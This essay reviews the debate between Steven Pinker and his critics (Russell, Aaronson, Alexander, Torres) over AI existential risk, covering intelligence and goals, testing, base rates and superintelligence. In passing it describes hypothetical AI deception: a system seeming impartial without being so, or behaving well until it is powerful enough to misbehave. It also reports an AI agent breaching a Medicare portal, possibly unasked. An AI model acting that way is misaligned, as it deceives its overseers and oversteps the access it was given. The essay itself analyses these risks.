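In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker also relies on his view that understanding what people mean is part of intelligence. Critics answer that understanding an intention differs from being motivated by it. A con artist may understand what a pensioner wants from an investment and use that knowledge to take the money. Russell suspected that Pinker was using "intelligent" to mean always behaving as people would wish. Under that definition, he said, intelligent machines would not be dangerous, but engineers would still have to find out how to build them.

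Pinker's own premises favour the critics here, because he distinguishes being smart from wanting something in the same chapter. Under that distinction, understanding someone's wishes is a skill and caring about them is a goal, so a system could have the skill without the goal. Pinker relies on the distinction when he denies that intelligence makes a system want power, but drops it when he suggests that intelligence makes a system want to be helpful.

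Pinker offered Russell one way to close the gap. A creature whose interests depend on how others treat it has to persuade them, and it can't do that by insisting that only its own interests count, so it is forced towards something like the Golden Rule. The argument is respectable in moral philosophy, but it applies only while the creature needs other people's cooperation. Pinker thinks an AI would still need that cooperation, at least for chips and electricity. His critics worry about an AI that no longer needs it, or that finds it easier to seem impartial than to be impartial.

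A better version of Pinker's point is that if a system already has a good idea of what people mean, its developers don't need the complete list of human values that Russell feared they would have to write. They can try to train the system to do what people mean. This makes the old stories about literal-minded genies less worrying than they looked in 2018. The training might still not work, because developers can reward only the behaviour they see.

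### Testing and ordinary engineering

Pinker's last argument is that engineers test things. He likes to quote Russell himself, who said that nobody talks about building bridges that don't fall down because "they just call it building bridges". Pinker thinks avoiding idiotic side effects is likewise part of building an AI that works.

Russell accepted the comparison but drew the opposite lesson, arguing that safety engineering consists largely of describing terrible failures in advance. For example, a nuclear engineer asks what would happen if the molten sodium in one set of pipes met the water in another, and colleagues change the design. Pinker said he fully supported that, but he thought scenarios such as flooded towns and compulsory cancer experiments were too far from any reasonable failure to belong in safety engineering, particularly when people called them "existential".

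Russell also doubted that testing would be enough. He said Intel tested its Pentium chip on billions of multiplications and still missed a fault that made it get some answers wrong. An AI is harder to check than a chip because the tester would have to simulate the world to know what the system will do to it. Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want and so have a reason to defer to them. He admitted that this approach has problems too, since people's wants change and such a machine might change them to suit itself.

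A commenter on the Hanania exchange found another weakness in Pinker's appeal to safety culture. Household wiring caused many fires and electrocutions before engineers developed good safeguards, and flying became safe only after thousands of deaths. The fall in accident rates that Pinker celebrates came from studying accidents. This method works very well when most people survive to study what went wrong. It would also work for AI if failures grew more serious gradually, as Pinker's belief that AI will develop in increments implies. The critics, however, fear a system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to misbehave, like the one in the invented example.

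Pinker answered Russell's doubts about testing by arguing that if the world is too complicated for engineers to foresee everything a machine might do, it is also too complicated for the machine to foresee everything people might do. That makes the flawless schemes in AI risk scenarios hard to believe. His argument counts against an all-knowing AI, but it is less reassuring about one that makes mistakes and still plans better than its opponents. How much better a machine could get at planning depends on what intelligence is.

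Russell and Pinker disagreed less about the likelihood of disaster than about the alignment argument. Russell said he didn't find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, because people would probably get early warnings and then either solve the problem or restrict the technology. But he thought they would do either only if somebody had talked about the danger first.

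### The Medicare breach

By September 2026, an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare portal. Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, takes the breach as proof that the real danger is mundane, and thinks the laboratories' fixation on a "machine god" is making it worse. The harm was mundane compared with taking over the world, but whether the cause was too depends on why the agent broke in. If someone told it to or carelessly gave it access, ordinary security work is the remedy. If it broke in unasked because that helped with some other task, it did on a small scale what Pinker's critics describe.

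Even an unprompted break-in would support only the modest claim that a machine can have goals its builders didn't intend, which is close to the claim Robbins attributes to Alexander. Pinker could accept this and still deny that it leads to doom.

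## Whether past progress and AI's past limits show that the risk is low

*Enlightenment Now* uses many graphs to show that people are living longer, safer and richer lives. Existential risk writers mostly accept the graphs. They object that an average can keep improving until the day of a disaster, and that the data can't include a kind of disaster that has never happened. One reader of Aaronson's review remarked that a second American civil war with a million dead would be a "relatively small blip" in Pinker's account of the past two centuries.

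Aaronson made the point with an imaginary book, published in 1923, about how much life had improved for Europe's Jews since their emancipation. Its author grants that past progress guarantees nothing, but argues that the Jews could lose everything only if antisemitic lunatics took over nearly all of Europe, proved extremely competent, and hunted down every Jew they could find, while the rest of the world somehow offered no escape. A sober reader in 1923 would have expected life to keep improving, with a few setbacks.

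Aaronson chose this example knowing the outcome, and nobody has counted the optimistic books from 1923 that turned out to be right. Still, the example shows a weakness in any argument that a catastrophe is unlikely because too many things would have to go wrong. The events on the list weren't independent, and several of them followed together once the Nazis controlled Germany. Pinker's complaint about chains of dubious assumptions has the same weakness. Multiplying the separate probabilities of the assumptions gives too low a result if the truth of one makes the next more likely.

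In *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*, Torres adds that a past without disaster is even weaker evidence of safety when the disaster would have left nobody to observe it. Survivors always look back on a past without extinction, however likely extinction was. Torres calls this the observation selection effect and quotes the astronomer Milan Ćirković, who considers it a fallacy to stop worrying because no existential disaster has happened in a million years. The effect matters less for a nuclear war that many people would survive.

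Pinker observes that biological weapons have played little part in war since an international convention banned them in 1972. The 2018 reply on the EA Forum accuses him of "normalcy bias", the assumption that what hasn't happened yet won't happen, and points out that scientists in Canada had recently rebuilt the horsepox virus from scratch for $100,000. The charge is only partly fair, since Pinker also argues that breeding a perfect plague germ would require Nazi-like experiments on living people.

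### What eighty quiet years can prove

A clean record is weak evidence that a risk is low. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, roughly 80 years ago. If the chance of nuclear war were 3.75 per cent each year, the chance of getting through 80 years without one would be 0.9625 to the power of 80, or just under 5 per cent. At the usual 95 per cent confidence, then, the record rules out yearly risks above about 3.75 per cent, but not lower ones. (Dividing 3 by the number of years without nuclear war gives the same limit.) A yearly risk of 3.75 per cent would mean about an 85 per cent chance of nuclear war within 50 years.

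That is only an upper limit on the risk. The same record is consistent with a risk of zero, and with the yearly risk of 0.5 per cent that Aaronson uses as an example. At 0.5 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for 80 years is about two in three, but the chance of a nuclear war in the next 50 years is still 22 per cent.

The rule sets no limit on the risk from a machine that doesn't exist yet, because such a machine has no record of years without a catastrophe. The record of today's AI is some evidence about its successors, but only to the extent that they resemble it.

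But Pinker doesn't make this mistake in its simplest form. In a passage that Torres reproduces, he discusses scientists who plot the sizes of past wars or cyberattacks to estimate the odds of an enormous one. He thinks the data at the extreme end are too erratic for that and concludes, "All we know is that very bad things can happen." On climate change he is only "conditionally optimistic", because he thinks problems can be solved, but only with effort.

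Pinker concludes from the trends that people who notice a problem and work on it often succeed. That is a reasonable lesson and a good argument against fatalism, but it doesn't establish how likely a catastrophe is. Pinker needs some other reason for the estimate he gives at the start of the passage, where he calls such disasters "highly improbable events".

### The odds of extinction

Alexander does give numbers. Pinker takes one in five from *My AI Opinions* (2026), a list of beliefs that Alexander posted after someone misinterpreted him, and one in three from another post. Robbins puts Alexander at 25 to 30 per cent. The spread fits Pinker's description of such figures as moods, since measurements would vary less. Pinker adds that Alexander's range makes extinction more likely than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination. Unlike a bet on Rubio, though, a bet on extinction could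 never be collected, and Pinker had suggested in his September letter that bets should be about predictions one can verify.

Pinker's more basic complaint, in *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, is that discussions of AI doom have come "unmoored" from evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology, the history of technology and "real AI". If he is right, a precise estimate of the risk only makes it harder to see how little anyone knows.

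But Pinker is still judging a probability when he calls most doomer scenarios preposterous, even if he doesn't give a number. A government deciding how much to spend on AI safety also has to guess how likely a disaster is. Torres replies that the mere possibility of very bad outcomes justifies modest resources for studying them.

Uncertainty doesn't favour the low guess either. The EA Forum reply argues that doubt about a risk estimate adds to the reason for concern. For example, someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be one in ten thousand or one in ten should act as if it were about one in twenty, because the higher figure dominates the average. Pinker could answer that the even split is also made up, and that anybody can frighten people by including a large enough number. He would be right, and the two sides would still disagree about which numbers to include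 in the average.

Torres also lists the disjunction fallacy, the tendency to underrate the chance that at least one of several things will happen, among the biases that make people underestimate danger. If five independent routes to disaster each have a 5 per cent chance, the chance of at least one is about 23 per cent. Whether AI catastrophe is more like a series of steps that must all happen or a set of separate routes depends on the details of the scenario.

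Surveys can at least show how common the worry is among AI researchers. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at big AI conferences. Over half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The survey is better evidence than the informal Oxford one that Torres cited, because publishing on AI doesn't select for people who worry about extinction. It also counts against Pinker's 2018 claim that most AI researchers dismiss the threat. However, the question combined extinction with disempowerment, so the answers don't give the odds of extinction alone, and they are still guesses despite the large sample.

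### A faster Einstein

Pinker thinks AI doom is improbable mainly because of his account of intelligence. If no machine can be superintelligent, there is little need to estimate the odds of doom. He and Aaronson argued about this in the summer of 2022.

In the first round, which Aaronson (2022) published as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Pinker called most accounts of artificial general intelligence either circular or mystical. Since he defines intelligence by the goal it serves, he concluded that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments. He expected "just better and better gadgets" rather than an omnipotent superintelligence.

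Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of superintelligence and offered an example instead. He described an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would say, but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would find special relativity in hours and general relativity a few days later. He then added fast versions of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and Pinker himself, with thousands of copies talking to one another. These machines wouldn't know everything, and they would have to wait for people to run their experiments. But people would have little intellectual work left except to understand and carry out what the machines proposed. If a brain is a kind of computer, such a machine is possible in principle, and whether anyone can build one is an engineering question.

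Pinker replied that in many areas "Einstein was no Einstein". Einstein resisted quantum mechanics and thought that only a world government could save humanity, and Pinker said nobody would call a machine superintelligent for recommending world government in seconds. He also argued that the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so searching a thousand times faster barely helps. Finally, he repeated that "speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold", because experiments happen in real time.

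The argument about searching fails because Aaronson, as he explained in the comments, was imagining a sped-up version of a machine already as good as Einstein at finding shortcuts to the right theory. The argument about experiments is much better. If half the time in a research project goes to experiments that nobody can speed up, a thinker a thousand times faster finishes the project only about twice as fast. If experiments take a tenth of the time, the gain is nearly tenfold. Pinker's limit hardly applies to mathematics, which needs no laboratory. His argument therefore makes a sudden leap in every science at once less believable, but it doesn't rule out machines that far outthink people.

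### Whether intelligence comes in amounts

Pinker had long defended the general intelligence factor, or *g*, the statistical factor behind the finding that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The second round began when Aaronson's friend Sarah Constantin asked why a machine couldn't have much more of it than any human. In his reply, which Aaronson published in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Pinker called *g* "completely irrelevant to AI" because it measures differences among people, within the narrow human range, and doesn't explain how minds work. Better swimmers may also be better fencers and shooters on average, he argued, but that doesn't show how to build a superathlete. He added that if superintelligence meant a very high score on parts of an IQ test, computers had reached it in the 1970s, when a few lines of code could recall strings of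 digits better than any human.

Pinker compared superintelligence to Superman's powers, which anyone can define and would recognise but which don't correspond to any single thing in the world. Aaronson answered that if people would recognise a superintelligence, the remaining question is whether physics allows it. He thought it would be odd if the human brain were close to the best possible, since it had to fit through the birth canal and run on very little energy, and natural selection didn't favour skill at algebraic number theory. He added that a nineteenth-century sceptic could have mocked the idea of one machine for writing letters, playing music and doing sums.

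In his October 2026 letter, Alexander tried to avoid the definitions by arguing that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that the series will pass humans at some point. He also denied that *g* is unique to humans. Psychologists have found a similar factor in rats, he wrote, while Reader, Hager and Laland found one in primates and MacLean and colleagues found something like it in birds. He added that the AI models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts.

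Pinker's comparison with swimmers already allows for correlations like these. Newer models have had more computing power and better training, which would raise many abilities together even if the abilities worked in different ways, just as an expensive car tends to have both a better engine and a better stereo. But Alexander's argument doesn't depend on a single mechanism. If every relevant ability of AI keeps rising, it makes little difference to people whether a single thing called intelligence is causing it.

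Alexander does need the rise to continue. He concedes that it will level off eventually, but argues that nobody has a good reason to expect this to happen just below human level. This is an argument from a trend, which is what Pinker's critics accuse Pinker of making. However, Alexander's trend directly concerns the thing at issue, and new data arrive within months, so people can soon see if it fails. It still can't show that AI will surpass people at everything that matters. Aaronson's point about the constraints on human brains is a better reason to think AI could.

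### Pinker's forecasts

Alexander accuses Pinker of finding it "implausible that AI would get more intelligent than it was already" at each stage since GPT-2. He shows his first example, a doubt from 2019, as an image, which makes it harder to check than the later ones.

In 2022 Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis were finding silly mistakes in GPT-3's answers, some of them in simple addition. Pinker asked whether every larger model would avoid the mistakes of the one before, and answered, "Perhaps, though I doubt it". He thought that huge amounts of training text at best made up for having no model of the world. As Alexander says, GPT-4 had no trouble adding two and one, and a later OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. These results count against Pinker's doubt. Pinker had hedged, though, by writing that even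 if the mistakes disappeared, this wouldn't show that the models were approaching general intelligence.

Alexander's 2023 quotation is less fair. He quotes Pinker as saying "I doubt it will improve exponentially" but omits the end of the sentence, "but it will improve", which appears in the Harvard Gazette's *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?* (2023). The interviewer had asked about systems that might get exponentially better, and Pinker expected slower progress. He also expected human feedback to reduce blunders such as ChatGPT's failure to work out that a woman alive at 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. was alive at noon.

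It is hard to judge whether AI is improving exponentially without specifying what is improving. The philosophical paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues, much as Pinker does, that intelligence can't grow exponentially if there is no single scale to measure it on. But a measurable quantity can grow exponentially, such as the length of the tasks a model completes.

In both years, Pinker doubted a trend without predicting that AI would stop improving. He did predict a limit elsewhere in the Harvard Gazette interview, where he said that people have, "and probably always will have", devices that exceed humans in some challenges and not in others. This prediction matters far more to the alignment argument than his remark about exponentials, because it implies that AI probably won't come to exceed people at nearly everything. In 2022 he had been more careful, calling it "notoriously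 foolish" to say what a technology will never do. He had also admitted to overestimating AI in one case, saying he would have expected it to drive better than people years earlier.

According to Robbins, Pinker's November essay still treats intelligence as a mechanism and not an elixir.

### AI's abilities in late 2026

The best evidence for Alexander's view comes from mathematics. According to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis. The machine in Minsky's story seized the world's computers to settle the same problem. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

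In 2022 Aaronson used the coronavirus to distinguish two attitudes to a fast-growing phenomenon. In February 2020 sensible people looked for the flaw in alarming extrapolations, and in March they prepared for them to come true. He placed his own attitude to AI around 26 February. Pinker thought the analogy between infections and intelligence was unhelpful. Mowshowitz quotes Aaronson as reacting to the recent proofs with "HOLY SHIT" four times, which suggests that Aaronson has moved to the March attitude.

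Pinker can reply that mathematics is a special case because people can check a proof without waiting for an experiment. A machine can solve a famous problem and still be worse than people at many other tasks. In 2022 he pointed to driving, which has a simple goal but which machines had not mastered despite years of heavy investment. Aaronson answered that the best self-driving cars already seemed nearly as safe as human drivers.

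Weaknesses like these are specific to particular machines. GPT-4, for example, didn't share GPT-3's trouble with addition. Pinker predicted that AI would probably always fall short of people in some challenges, and neither current failures nor a few proofs can settle whether he is right.

His prediction could also be true without being reassuring. Aaronson imagined a mammoth watching the first humans arrive. The mammoth concedes that humans are cleverer, but reasons that intelligence is only one factor among many and that mammoths are much bigger and stronger. Humans exceeded mammoths in some challenges and not in others, and for a long time the mammoth would have been right not to worry.
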